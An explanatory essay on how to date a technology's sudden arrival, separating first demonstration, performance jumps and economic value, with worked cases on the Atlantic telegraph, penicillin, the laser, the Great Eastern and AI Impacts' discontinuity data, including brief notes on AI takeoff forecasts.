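# First demonstration, performance jump and economic value: three measures of how suddenly a technology arrives

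## Three ways a technology can arrive suddenly

People date a technology's arrival by when a device first worked, when a performance figure such as speed or crop yield rose far above its earlier trend, or when the technology began to change prices, output or the outcome of wars. These dates can be days or decades apart, so the same technology can look abrupt to one writer and gradual to another even though both have their facts right.

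### What each measure records

The *first demonstration* is the date on which a device or method first worked, under a stated criterion of what counts as working. It shows that the technology is possible. The criterion has to come with the date because a lamp that glows for a second and a lamp that burns all night demonstrate different things.

A *performance jump*, or discontinuity, is an improvement in a technology's performance that arrives earlier than the past trend predicts. Finding one requires a performance metric (a number that measures how well the technology does something) and enough earlier data to show a trend. The size of a jump is usually given in years of progress at the earlier rate.

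*Value arrival* is the period in which a technology yields substantial economic or military benefit, by a stated measure. It normally spans years, because users have to buy the technology, learn to use it and rearrange other activities around it.

A large jump in a performance measure does not necessarily mean a large jump in value. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, examined 38 historical trends and found 88 jumps of ten years or more. Of these, 81 were in what the group calls features, which are desirable characteristics, such as a ship's size or a lamp's brightness, that fall well short of the purpose of the whole effort. Trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, while trends closer to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day, averaged 0.3. The group chose trends that looked likely to contain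 jumps, so these counts can't be generalized to all technology, but they are a good reason not to infer value from a single performance record.

### A jump, a faster rate and a short gap

"Sudden" can also mean three different things. It can mean a *jump in level*, one large step after which progress may continue at its old pace. It can mean a *faster rate*, where each year brings more progress than a year used to, even if no single year stands out. Or it can mean a *short gap* between two dates, such as those of the first working device and the first useful one.

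The Eiffel Tower is a clear example of a performance jump. AI Impacts calculates that in 1889 it raised the record for the tallest structure ever built to a height that the earlier trend would have taken about 10,000 more years to reach. The figure is so large only because the record had been rising so slowly.

Optical fibre is closer to a case where only the rate of progress changed. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, reports that telecommunications performance, measured as bandwidth multiplied by distance, doubled every six years before fibre and every two years after it. Yet AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) lists no jump of more than ten years' progress on that metric between 1840 and 2015. Even the change of rate is debatable, since Korzekwa notes that a single accelerating curve also fits the whole period.

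For a short gap, the laser will do: surgeons used one successfully on an eye within 18 months of its invention in 1960.

A single event can combine a jump with a change in the rate of progress. In 1987 a new ceramic material raised the highest known superconducting temperature (the temperature below which a material loses all electrical resistance) by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. Around the same time, the yearly gain rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin. A claim that a technology arrived suddenly therefore needs to specify both the measure and the kind of change. For example, "Its economic value arrived suddenly" could mean that output rose in one step, that output began to grow faster, or that the benefits followed soon after the invention.

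### The transatlantic telegraph, 1858 and 1866

Until 1858 every message between Europe and North America went by ship. The Atlantic Telegraph Company's first cable snapped in 1857, and another attempt failed in June 1858. On 5 August 1858 two ships landed the ends of a cable about 2,000 miles long in Ireland and Newfoundland.

The date of the first demonstration depends on what counts as a demonstration. Electric current passed from shore to shore on 5 August, but nobody could yet read a message. The historian Bruce Hunt explains in *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable* that the receiving relays designed by Whitehouse, the company's electrician, needed a stronger current than the cable delivered. After a few days the operators in Ireland switched to an instrument made by the physicist William Thomson, in which a tiny mirror reflected a spot of light onto a screen,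 and even a very small current visibly moved the spot. At 1:45 in the morning of 10 August they read the words "Repeat, please." Newfoundland did not receive a whole word until 13 August. The first official message followed on 16 August.

The line was slow, though not quite as slow as its reputation. Korzekwa writes that it took an entire day to send a message the length of a couple of tweets. The usual evidence is Queen Victoria's 99-word greeting to President Buchanan, which took more than sixteen hours. Hunt points out that the operators spent far less time than that on sending, because Whitehouse had interrupted the message by having a crew lift part of the cable to look for a fault. Buchanan's 149-word reply took ten hours, or about fifteen words an hour, according to the Conversable Economist blog post *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018). At that rate, a 25-word message would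 have taken less than two hours. This was much slower than the ten words a minute Samuel Morse had promised when the company was founded, but still much faster than a steamship.

Accounts also differ on how long the cable lasted. Korzekwa gives three weeks, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* gives six, and the IET, a British engineering institution, dates the end to 20 October. They are probably using different criteria again. Operators could read messages from 10 August until about 1 September, and after that they received only isolated words. Whitehouse and his staff most likely hastened the failure by sending signals with his other equipment, induction coils five feet long, whose pulses of thousands of volts would have worsened existing flaws in the insulation.

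AI Impacts tracked the fastest system for sending a 140-character message across the Atlantic at each date. It found that the 1858 cable represented 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate, and that its 1866 replacement added a further jump of 1,335 years. The group has not thoroughly checked the underlying data, and it expected such a narrow measure to favour jumps because telegraphs that worked only on land were excluded. The result also depends on measuring speed, since the group found no jump in bandwidth multiplied by distance over a period that includes both cables. A record of the fastest systems also does not show the loss of service between September 1858 and July 1866, during which news crossed the ocean by steamer again.

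Investors valued the first cable highly, at least for a while, and the company's shares rose overnight from £340 to more than £900. The realised benefit was small. On 31 August the British government used the cable to cancel orders for two regiments in Canada to sail, which saved it about £50,000. For merchants, however, the line was "too slow for commercial purposes", according to *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (Steinwender 2018), the main study of how the cable's successor affected trade.

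That successor carried its first message on 28 July 1866 and then worked reliably; when it broke down, engineers usually repaired it within days. Messages were expensive, at five to ten dollars a word according to American Heritage's *Time Machine*, but cotton prices were among the first sent. The effect is easiest to measure in cotton because newspapers in New York and Liverpool printed prices for the same grade every working day.

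Steinwender collected these prices, along with exports, freight costs and the age of the latest foreign news, for 604 working days from July 1865 to July 1867. After the cable, the average age of the latest Liverpool news in New York fell from 10.03 working days to 1.31. The average difference between the Liverpool and New York prices fell by 35 percent, from 2.56 to 1.65 pence a pound, and the variance of that difference fell by 93 percent. Average daily exports from New York to Liverpool rose by 37 percent.

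Before the cable, New York exporters learned of Liverpool prices only when a steamer brought the news. At the end of September 1865, the Liverpool price rose 12 percent in two days. A steamer that reached New York on 2 October carried prices from 23 September, so exporters there did not learn of the rise until 9 October, when the New York price jumped and shipments increased.

Comparing one year with the next could pick up other changes, such as the recovery from the American Civil War, which had ended only three months before the data begin. When Steinwender allowed for transport costs and the supply of cotton reaching New York, the fall in the average price difference stayed the same. She also used differences in steamer crossing times caused by the weather. Even before the cable, the price difference swung less when news was fresher. The swings grew again when the cable broke down after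 1866. The post-war recovery is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

To turn prices into a value, Steinwender calculated the loss that merchants' outdated information caused. For each shipment the loss is at least

(Liverpool price on arrival − New York price at departure − transport cost)² ÷ 2(*b*<sub>D</sub> + *b*<sub>S</sub>)

where *b*<sub>D</sub> and *b*<sub>S</sub> are the slopes of the demand and supply curves, that is, how strongly the price responds to quantity. A merchant with perfect foresight would ship until the bracket came to zero. Because the formula squares the error, a few large misjudgements cost more than many small ones, and about three-quarters of the gain from the telegraph came from the smaller swings in the price difference. The total gain was about 8 percent of the annual value of American cotton exports, with a range of 4 to 13 percent. Steinwender compares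 the narrowing of the price difference to the removal of a 7 percent tariff.

The cable also changed the market for shares. Fessenden (2018), in *The Great Telegraph Breakthrough of 1866*, cites the economist Christopher Hoag's work on shares of the New York and Erie Railroad, which were traded on both sides of the Atlantic. The price difference between the two markets was 5 to 10 percent before the cable and 2 to 3 percent after it. Other benefits took years. Merchants began transatlantic trading in cotton futures (contracts to deliver cotton later at an agreed price) only around 1868, and organised exchanges for them followed in the 1870s. Steinwender's model predicted that Liverpool's cotton stocks would fall. They did not fall in the first year, but over five years they dropped to about half their earlier level. This saved storage costs, which her 8 percent leaves out. The cable's economic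 value therefore arrived abruptly through cotton prices but gradually through changes in how merchants organised the trade.

### Disagreements about AI

AI Impacts gathered its cases to help judge whether AI performance will jump on the way to human-level ability, which researchers dispute. Some of them may only seem to disagree. Suppose one person expects a laboratory to one day show a system that does something no machine has done before, and another expects AI to raise economic growth slowly over many years. Both can be right, just as New Yorkers could celebrate the transatlantic cable in August 1858 while cotton merchants still waited for the steamer. The two forecasters disagree only if one of them also thinks the new system will be widely useful at once. That would be unusual if Korzekwa is right that the first version of a technology almost always has very little practical value, though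 it tends to improve quickly. This is his impression from history, which he has not tested statistically, and he names the atomic bomb as the clearest exception. He also allows that a multi-billion-dollar state effort could make the first version of an AI capability strategically important. Forecasts of an AI "takeoff" need the same care, because some definitions require a rise in ability and others a rise in impact.

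### The order of work

A reader with a historical case or a forecast to judge can take the measures in this order:

1. Fix the technology and its use. Morse's line between Washington and Baltimore worked in 1844, so "the telegraph" and "the telegraph across the Atlantic" are different cases with different dates.
2. Date the first demonstration. Write down what counts as working before looking for the date, or the most famous event will tend to set the criterion.
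3. Calculate the performance jump. Choose a metric that has a record from before the event, and try at least one other metric to see whether the jump survives.
4. Measure the value. Name the benefit and who received it, find figures from before and after, and check what else changed in the same years.
5. Compare the results, keeping jumps, rates and gaps apart. For the Atlantic cable, the demonstration and the larger speed jump both fall in August 1858, and the measurable gain to the cotton trade begins eight years later, within days of the new line's opening.

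## Dating the first demonstration

The date of a first demonstration depends on what the device must do to count as working. Four criteria are in common use, and they give different dates for many technologies.

### Four criteria

The loosest criterion is that someone has shown the principle in a laboratory. It gives the earliest date on which an informed person could have known the technology was possible, so it suits questions about how long knowledge takes to become a product. But most principles have precursors, and the search for the earliest can go back a long way.

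A *first working device* does the intended job at least once, however badly. The date it first worked is often easy to find because the builders usually wrote it down.

A *repeatable device* is one that works more than once, preferably for people who did not build it. Requiring repeatability rules out flukes and exaggerated claims, but it makes the date depend partly on how soon anyone tried to copy the result.

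A *useful device* does a job that somebody wanted done for its own sake. The date of the first such device is the one that matters most to a patient or a buyer. However, the device already has some value by then, so a gap measured from that date will look short.

### Penicillin

On 3 September 1928 the bacteriologist Alexander Fleming returned from holiday to St Mary's Hospital in London and noticed a blob of mould on a culture dish, surrounded by a clear zone where no bacteria grew. According to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*, Fleming found that the "mold juice" killed many harmful bacteria, but his assistants could not isolate the active substance, which was very unstable, and later attempts elsewhere also failed. His paper of June 1929 mentioned medical treatment only in passing. Bacteriologists had an immediate use for the juice because it killed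 some species in a mixed culture and spared others. Penicillin was therefore useful as a laboratory tool by about 1929, but the dates below are for penicillin as a medicine.

Penicillin first worked as a medicine earlier than most accounts suggest. In 1930 Cecil Paine, a pathologist in Sheffield, successfully used it to treat newborns with gonococcal eye infections, according to Henry (2019) in *Etymologia*. Hardly anyone explored the treatment further for the next ten years.

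Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford began purifying penicillin in earnest in 1939. They extracted it from the filtered mould broth into a solvent, moved it back into water and removed the remaining impurities. On 25 May 1940 Florey injected eight mice with deadly streptococci and gave four of them penicillin. By the next morning the four untreated mice were dead and the other four were alive. On 1 July the team repeated the test with 50 mice. All 25 untreated mice died within sixteen hours, while 24 of the 25 treated mice were alive ten days later.

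On 12 February 1941 the team began treating Albert Alexander, a policeman with a life-threatening infection of the face and lungs. He improved within days, but the penicillin ran out and he died in March. Other patients recovered that spring.

Producing enough of the drug took three more years. At first the Oxford team grew the mould on the surface of liquid in baths, bedpans and milk churns. A US government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, raised the yield tenfold by adding corn-steep liquor, a waste product of starch-making. *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) reports that a mouldy cantaloupe from a market supplied a strain that made six times as much penicillin as Fleming's. Drug companies learned to grow the mould throughout deep, aerated tanks, and on 1 March 1944 Pfizer opened the first commercial plant to do this on a large scale. American output rose from 21 billion units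 in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945. The price of 100,000 units fell from twenty dollars in 1943 to less than ten cents in 1949.

The date when penicillin became economically valuable could be put a little before or after the Pfizer plant opened. Gaynes writes that stocks already met the needs of the Allied forces in September 1943, although civilians still faced rationing and output rose about eighty-fold the following year. American pharmacies began ordinary sales on 15 March 1945.

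### The laser

A laser produces a narrow beam of a single colour through stimulated emission. In this process, light passing through a material triggers atoms that already hold extra energy to give off more light of exactly the same kind.

Charles Townes and his student James Gordon used this process in 1954 to build the maser, which produces microwaves. Whether the maser also demonstrated the principle of the laser is debatable. Townes at first dismissed extending the method to visible light. By December 1958 he and Arthur Schawlow had published a detailed proposal for doing so, and in 1960 they received a patent. They had not built a laser, as CBS News' *The Laser Gets Ready to Turn 50* points out, so the patent can't be used to date the first demonstration.

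Theodore Maiman of Hughes Research Laboratories built the first laser. On 16 May 1960 he tested a small ruby rod with silvered ends, placed inside a coiled photographic flash lamp. According to HRL Laboratories' *The First Laser*, weak flashes produced only ruby's ordinary red glow, which faded over about three milliseconds. He knew the laser worked when stronger flashes produced abrupt, intense pulses instead. Hughes announced the result on 7 July, and two other laboratories had working copies within weeks. The first copy belonged to the Technical Research Group, a small company, according to Hecht's *The Birth of the Laser Industry*.

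Charles Campbell, an eye surgeon in New York, treated the first human patient with a laser on 22 November 1961, to reattach a retina. Some historians call this operation a success, while Ophthalmology Times' *60 years of laser technology* describes the first attempt as not overly successful compared with the xenon lamps eye surgeons already used. The laser may have worked on the patient without improving on the lamps, so both accounts can be true. The ruby laser's red light was also of limited use against diseases of the retina's blood vessels. The blue-green argon laser, introduced in 1969, worked better on these diseases and became the mainstream tool, according to *Laser Treatment for Diabetic Retinopathy*.

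Lasers can also measure distance, by timing a pulse's trip to a target and back. Daniel Nieuwsma, a physicist who had worked at Hughes, told CBS News that the company started a rangefinder project in 1961. In May 1962 researchers detected a laser beam reflected from the Moon, according to Optica's *History of Laser Remote Sensing, Laser Radar, and Lidar*. *How the Military Responded to the Laser* (Seidel, 1988) cites Army reports from December 1962 and April 1963 on a ruby laser for ranging and on tests of a battery-operated rangefinder. By the mid-1970s a hand-held model was standard Army equipment, and Hughes was earning $50 million to $100 million a year from rangefinders. HRL Laboratories, the successor to Maiman's laboratory, says rangefinding was a multibillion-dollar industry for Hughes by the 1970s, which is hard to reconcile with those sales.

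### How far the gap moves

Each penicillin gap in the table ends at the opening of Pfizer's plant, and each eye surgery gap ends at the introduction of the argon laser.

| Criterion | Penicillin as a medicine | Gap to March 1944 | Laser in eye surgery | Gap to 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | September 1928 | 15½ years | 1954 (maser) | about 15 years |
| First working device | 1930 (Paine) | about 14 years | May 1960 | about 9 years |
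| Repeatable | July 1940 | 3 years 8 months | Summer 1960 | about 9 years |
| Useful | Spring 1941 | just under 3 years | November 1961 | 7 to 8 years |

Paine's patients benefited too, so on a literal reading 1930 also belongs in the last row. But that row covers only purified penicillin, the form doctors went on to use.

The criterion matters a great deal for penicillin, because so little happened between 1930 and 1939. For the laser, it matters much less once Maiman's device exists, and the choice of end point matters more. The first eye operation came eighteen months after May 1960, but the rangefinder took about fifteen years to become standard Army equipment. Korzekwa writes that lasers found practical applications very quickly, but he is counting from the invention to the first eye surgery and the early rangefinders, not to widespread use.

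### Why first versions are usually poor

Korzekwa claims that the first working versions of technologies almost always have very low practical value. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first aeroplane to cross it took the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed in Ireland. Oxford's apparatus did not purify enough penicillin to save Alexander, and the spot of light from Maiman's laser was too dim to photograph for publication. Korzekwa also includes the 1858 Atlantic cable.

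Korzekwa's explanation is that people racing towards a milestone improve the few properties it requires and sacrifice the rest. To fly a First World War bomber across an ocean, for example, its builders needed range above all and could give up its ability to carry bombs. Keeping every practical feature would have made the job harder and given rivals more time. Korzekwa thinks this is partly why Maiman won, since his competitors were working on lasers that had clearer practical uses but were much harder to get right. Builders also learn from a crude device how to make a better one.

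He argues that rapid improvement tends to follow because the first builders leave many easy improvements undone and manufacturers learn from each unit they make. The average speed of an Atlantic crossing doubled over roughly 300 years of sail, then doubled in about 50 years of steam, and doubled twice in less than 40 years of flight. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945. After 1960, lasers doubled it every six months for more than fifteen years, a roughly billionfold increase. Computer hardware is his main counterexample, because it improved at a remarkably steady rate even when the underlying technology changed.

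Whether penicillin fits the pattern depends on which event counts as the first demonstration. Production grew enormously within five years of the mouse tests of 1940, but Gaynes finds that a decade passed after Fleming's observation with no progress in isolating the drug. The claim that first versions have low value also depends on the definition, since it can't be true if "first version" means the first useful one.

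Korzekwa acknowledges the limits of his evidence. Most of his cases began as candidates for performance jumps, many of them suggested by members of the public, and the researchers favoured those with clear metrics. He also leaves out technologies that have not yet been useful outside scientific research, such as gravitational-wave detectors. This exclusion makes the pattern less helpful to a forecaster, who can't tell whether a poor new device will improve quickly or never find a use.

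His other two patterns are that lesser-known advances usually come before the famous one and that experts disagree about what will work almost until it does. He gives a roughly 50 percent chance that at least one of the four patterns is mostly wrong. If the four were independent and equally likely to be mostly wrong, which he does not say, the chance for each would be about 16 percent. He expects new evidence mainly to narrow the range of technologies the patterns apply to.

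### Is the starting point arbitrary?

A sceptic can object that the starting point for gaps like these is arbitrary, so a historian can choose one that gives the gap they want. The steam engine has several possible starting points. In the first century AD Hero of Alexandria described a hollow ball that spun when steam escaped from it. Denis Papin experimented with a steam-driven piston around 1690, Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and an engine by Thomas Newcomen was draining a coal mine by 1712. Steam engines were not good enough to move vehicles until about 1800, so the gap is more than 1,700 years from Hero, about a century from Savery and just under 90 years from Newcomen.

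This is a good argument against reporting a gap without a criterion, but it is much weaker once the historian names the job the technology must do. If the job is to drain a mine by burning fuel, Hero's ball no longer counts, because it pumped nothing. A historian who accepts any working device could choose Savery's pump, and one who requires commercial success would choose Newcomen's engine. Their dates are only fourteen years apart. The best practice is to state the criterion and also report the gap under at least one other, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the choice. Some technologies, such as guns, developed so gradually that even a strict criterion may give a range of decades.

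### Common errors

Writers often mistake a famous success for the first one. The review *Microbial Resistance Movements* calls Alexander's treatment in 1941 the first recorded use of penicillin in a human, but Paine had used it eleven years earlier, and doctors in New York had given it to two patients in October 1940. The American Chemical Society more carefully describes Alexander as the first recipient of the Oxford penicillin. This is still slightly wrong, because the Oxford team had injected Elva Akers, who was dying of cancer, in January 1941 to check that the drug was safe. Similarly, *Paradigm shift in future biophotonics for imaging and therapy* credits Leon Goldman with the first medical use of a laser in 1962, the year after Campbell's operation.

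A broader category can move the date even earlier. According to *Antimicrobial drug resistance against Escherichia coli*, doctors gave hundreds of patients a bacterial extract called pyocyanase between the 1890s and the 1910s. Penicillin, which is often called the first antibiotic, came later.

A first demonstration is easy to miss if it was kept secret. During the German occupation of the Netherlands, a company in Delft produced penicillin from July 1944 under the code name Bacinol. It started selling the drug in January 1946, so a historian who relied on sales records would date Dutch production eighteen months late. Gaynes notes that information about this work has been available only since the early 2000s. Researchers at the Avco Everett laboratory in Massachusetts demonstrated a new type of high-power gas laser in 1966, but the results stayed classified until 1970.

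The record should also include failures. If it omits the unsuccessful attempts to purify penicillin after 1928, the long delay looks like the result of neglect alone, when part of the cause was that the substance kept breaking down.

Simple dating errors matter most when the gap is short. Gaynes dates the first mouse experiment to May 1939, but the Oxford team published it in August 1940, and the American Chemical Society also places it in 1940. Using the wrong year would lengthen a gap of less than four years to almost five.

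The hardest error for a reader to detect is choosing the criterion after seeing the result, because every date can still be correct. A writer can make penicillin look fast by counting the three years from Alexander to Pfizer's plant, or slow by counting the sixteen and a half years from Fleming to sale in pharmacies. Fixing the criterion in advance prevents this only if the writer also fixes the end point in advance.

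## Calculating the size of a performance jump

Calculating how many years early a new record came takes only simple arithmetic, but the answer depends heavily on the metric and on the curve used to extend the trend.

### From records to years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure behind the figures for the Eiffel Tower and the Atlantic cables. It has five steps:

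1. Choose a metric. A new cotton gin, which pulls the seeds out of cotton, might greatly increase the pounds a worker can clean in a day and barely change the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth.
2. Gather past records and their dates. AI Impacts used the best figure it was confident of at each date, and tested a point for a jump only if it had at least two earlier ones.
3. Fit a past rate. The group assumed either a straight line (the same gain every year) or an exponential curve (the same percentage gain every year) unless the data very clearly followed another shape. It took the average rate between the first and last points of the trend.
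4. Compare the new point with the value the trend predicts for that date.
5. Convert the surplus into years of progress at the past rate.

For a straight line, the last two steps come down to

years early = (new value − last record) ÷ yearly gain − years since the last record

In AI Impacts' example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and records had been rising by 2 units a year. A new device now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and five of those years have passed, so the device is 95 years early.

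Subtracting the elapsed time keeps delayed progress from counting as a jump. If a field makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's worth at once, it is exactly on trend.

For an exponential curve, the formula is

years early = ln(new value ÷ expected value) ÷ *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm and *g* is the annual log growth rate. To find *g*, take ln(last record ÷ first record) and divide it by the number of years between the two. The expected value is the last record multiplied by e<sup>*gt*</sup>, where *t* is the number of years since that record.

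### The SS Great Eastern

The Great Eastern, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel's iron steamship launched in 1858, is a good example. No complete record of the world's largest ships exists for the period, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares the Great Eastern with the Royal Navy's largest warships. This is reasonable because the largest ship in the world three years earlier, the liner Persia, was only slightly bigger than the biggest warships. The metric is an old measure of cargo capacity that shipbuilders calculated from a ship's length and width.

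The navy's largest ship measured 1,522 tons in 1637 and 3,853 tons in 1855. The growth rate *g* is therefore ln(3,853 ÷ 1,522) ÷ 218, or 0.00426, about 0.43 percent a year. At that rate the record would have reached about 3,903 tons in 1858. The Great Eastern measured 22,990 tons. ln(22,990 ÷ 3,903) is 1.773, and dividing that by *g* gives about 416, so the ship was about 416 years early. AI Impacts gets 407 years using weight instead of capacity.

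Other curves give very different results. AI Impacts calculated the 416-year and 11-year results in this table, and the other two come from applying the same formulas to the same tonnages.

| Trend fitted to the navy's tonnages | Years early |
|---|---|
| Straight line from 1637 | about 1,790 |
| Exponential from 1637 | 416 |
| Exponential from 1804 | about 214 |
| Hyperbola | 11 |

A hyperbola rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date, at which it becomes infinite. AI Impacts noticed that 1 ÷ tonnage³ fell by roughly the same amount each year and would have reached zero in about 1869. On that trend, ships would have reached infinite size by 1869, so no ship launched in 1858 could have been more than 11 years early. A ship a hundred times larger would have got the same score. For weight, the limit is 13 years.

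The hyperbola deserves consideration because it fits the warship data well. Warship tonnage shows eleven jumps of more than ten years when measured against the usual linear and exponential trends, but none against the hyperbola. However, the curve was bound to fail by 1869, and a shipbuilder who relied on it would soon have been badly wrong. The exponential is a better basis for a forecast, although its result still halves if the trend starts in 1804.

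Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* uses a simpler check, which counts how many years everyone else took to catch up. By this measure the Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was about 41 years early, because no passenger ship was longer until the Oceanic in 1899. The check doesn't require a curve, but nobody could have calculated the result when the Great Eastern was launched.

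Sempere also studied the time needed to travel round the world, which can be measured in days or as the logarithm of days. The first flight to set a record, in 1931, was 11 years early when the trend is measured in days and 40.5 years early when it is measured in logarithms. For Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961, the figures are 1 year and 27.5 years. Logarithms make more sense here because a straight line through the number of days would eventually predict a negative travel time.

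Expressing jumps in years can also mislead when the underlying rates of progress differ, so a reader needs the ratio of the new value to the old one as well. In 1876 Rouen Cathedral became the tallest freestanding structure then in existence. It was only 2.5 percent taller than the previous holder, but the record had risen so slowly that the cathedral counts as about 300 years early. In 1957 pellets launched into space travelled roughly 645 times as far from the ground as the previous record. They count as only 35 years early because altitude records were already climbing fast.

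### What AI Impacts found

AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of abrupt progress from social media, a public bounty and a search for steep-looking graphs. It ended up with 38 trends that had usable data, and found at least one jump of more than ten years in 20 of them and at least one of more than a century in 15.

Many of these jumps are less impressive than they sound, because the earlier data were too sparse or noisy to show where the trend was heading. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump clearly broke with an established trend, and the group called those that did *robust*. Ten events produced robust jumps of more than a century:

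- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the Great Eastern
- the 1858 and 1866 Atlantic cables
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German long-range gun of the First World War
- the first intercontinental missile
- the 1987 superconductor
- nuclear weapons, for the energy they release per unit of weight

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) expected further checking to change this list by no more than three entries. She had already corrected enough errors in the data to assume that others remained.

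Four of the ten events concern speed across the Atlantic, a metric that combines speed with a minimum range. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner six years later, so with enough range it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, but none could cross the ocean without stopping until 1919. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liner, so sixteen years of gradual improvement appeared in the metric all at once, as a jump of 351 years.

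The missile is a similar case. It has no power for most of its flight, so it must start out extremely fast to reach another continent. Grace estimates that the shortest Atlantic crossing required about 7,000 knots, while the fastest aircraft in the series had reached only 288. Anyone following the steady rise in rocket speeds could have predicted a large jump in the transatlantic record.

About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, and such jumps accounted for an average of 14 percent of a trend's total progress. AI Impacts treats these rates as a loose upper bound for similar technologies because it went looking for jumps. The bound is uncertain because the researchers examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps.

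### Features, performance and value

AI Impacts also sorted its metrics by how closely they matched what people wanted from the technology. It separated technical features, which are basic physical quantities such as the energy of particles in an accelerator, from product features, such as a ship's size. It also used two broader kinds of metric. A *performance proxy* roughly measures how well a technology achieves its purpose, such as how effective a syphilis treatment is. A *value proxy* also accounts for cost, as the real price of books does.

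| Type of metric | Trends | Jumps over 10 years | Jumps per trend | Jumps over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 32 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Product performance proxy | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 |

The difference makes sense, because an engineer can push one feature a long way by giving up others. The Great Eastern was enormous, but its first American voyage earned $120,000 instead of the $700,000 its owners had expected. Its holds were never full, and its owners sold it after years of losses. It then proved useful for laying the 1866 Atlantic cable. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, when the earlier record was about a mile by Grace's figures, but it carried a small payload and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city.

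Penicillin is the reverse case, a valuable technology without a jump. Grace reports that American deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in broad use. The drug doesn't seem to have been much more effective than the medicine it replaced, provided patients took it. Its main advantage was a far less unpleasant treatment. The group looked for a jump in the overall burden of treatment, including side effects, but had no good numbers for it.

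The table is based on very little data, however. The average of 0.3 comes from two jumps in six trends, so one more jump would have raised it to 0.5. The 16 product features also overlap. The Empire State Building, for example, counts as a jump in four trends, because the group tracked buildings and several definitions of the tallest structure separately. The evidence on value itself is even weaker, because the group had only three value proxies. Grace notes that these were particularly hard to measure, so the group could easily have missed jumps in them. The results therefore can't establish that value rarely jumps.

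### When the rate changes more than the level

Physicists had slowly raised the highest superconducting temperature since 1911, and the accepted theory seemed to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* records a ceramic that reached 35 kelvin in 1986 and a material that reached 93 kelvin in 1987. By 1993 the record was above 130 kelvin. The 1987 jump equaled 140 years of progress at the previous rate, but only about nine years at the rate that followed.

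Land speed records changed pace even more sharply. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, the record rose by 1.8 miles an hour each year before jet-powered cars took over in the 1960s, and by 164 miles an hour each year for a short time afterwards, about ninety times as fast. Yet fitting a single straight line to the whole history gives no jump of more than ten years, while fitting several lines gives four jumps of 12 to 25 years. For these cars, the change in the rate describes what happened much better than the size of any jump.

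Grace counted 15 trends with a relatively sharp change of rate, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The method probably explains some of the overlap, because AI Impacts generally started a new trend only at the third point of a faster period and so compared the first points with the old, slower rate. If the link is real, a jump is a warning that more fast progress may follow.

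*Jolting Technologies* (2025), a paper about AI progress, uses a stricter definition of acceleration, in which the growth rate must increase over time. This excludes some curves that rise faster than an exponential, such as *t* · e<sup>*kt*</sup>, whose growth rate, *k* + 1/*t*, falls over time. The hyperbola for warships would qualify, because its percentage growth increases every year. According to the paper, this kind of acceleration may coincide with an abrupt change.

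### Two early AI series

Two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither contained a ten-year jump. Both cover the period up to 2018, so they are now mainly useful as history and as lessons in method.

The first series comes from ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs labelled photographs. The best entry in 2010 had an error rate of 28.2 percent, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. In 2011 no team got below 25 percent. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, cut the rate to 16.4 percent.

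AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three years ahead of the trend if the error rate follows a straight line, four years if its logarithm does, and six if its reciprocal (one divided by the rate) does. The group found the logarithm and the reciprocal more plausible, since cutting an error rate from 2 percent to 1 is much harder than cutting it from 50 percent to 49. But with data from only two earlier contests, nobody could tell which curve was right. AlexNet's small score is therefore weak evidence about its importance.

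Chess has a much longer record. A Swedish association rated programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the best rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. Ratings rose so steadily that a jump in 2008, equal to four years of progress, stands out. Part of that jump came from faster computers, which the association introduced at the same time as a strong new program. The average program on the list gained 120 points from the faster hardware.

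The 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world champion Garry Kasparov does not appear as a jump in the Swedish series. It was a milestone because a machine passed the best human, which can happen without unusually fast progress that year. A newer rating can extend the series only if it comes from the same list, because ratings depend on the pool of players. This applies to the rating of about 3653 that Jacobs gives the program Stockfish in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*.

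### Can someone always find a smooth metric?

Critics of this approach argue that a historian can make any technology look gradual by choosing the right graph. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that progress can look steady in hindsight, when people know which metric to plot, even if it did not look steady at the time. A commenter on the blog adds that after the event someone can always find a measure, group or period that roughly fits a straight line. Another commenter, replying to Korzekwa, doubts that anyone would have thought beforehand of drawing a trend through the power of explosives.

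It is also easy to construct a metric that contains a jump. AI Impacts imagines a graph of seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street, which jumps when her household discovers the cheapest shop. The group left out metrics constructed this way, and those that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

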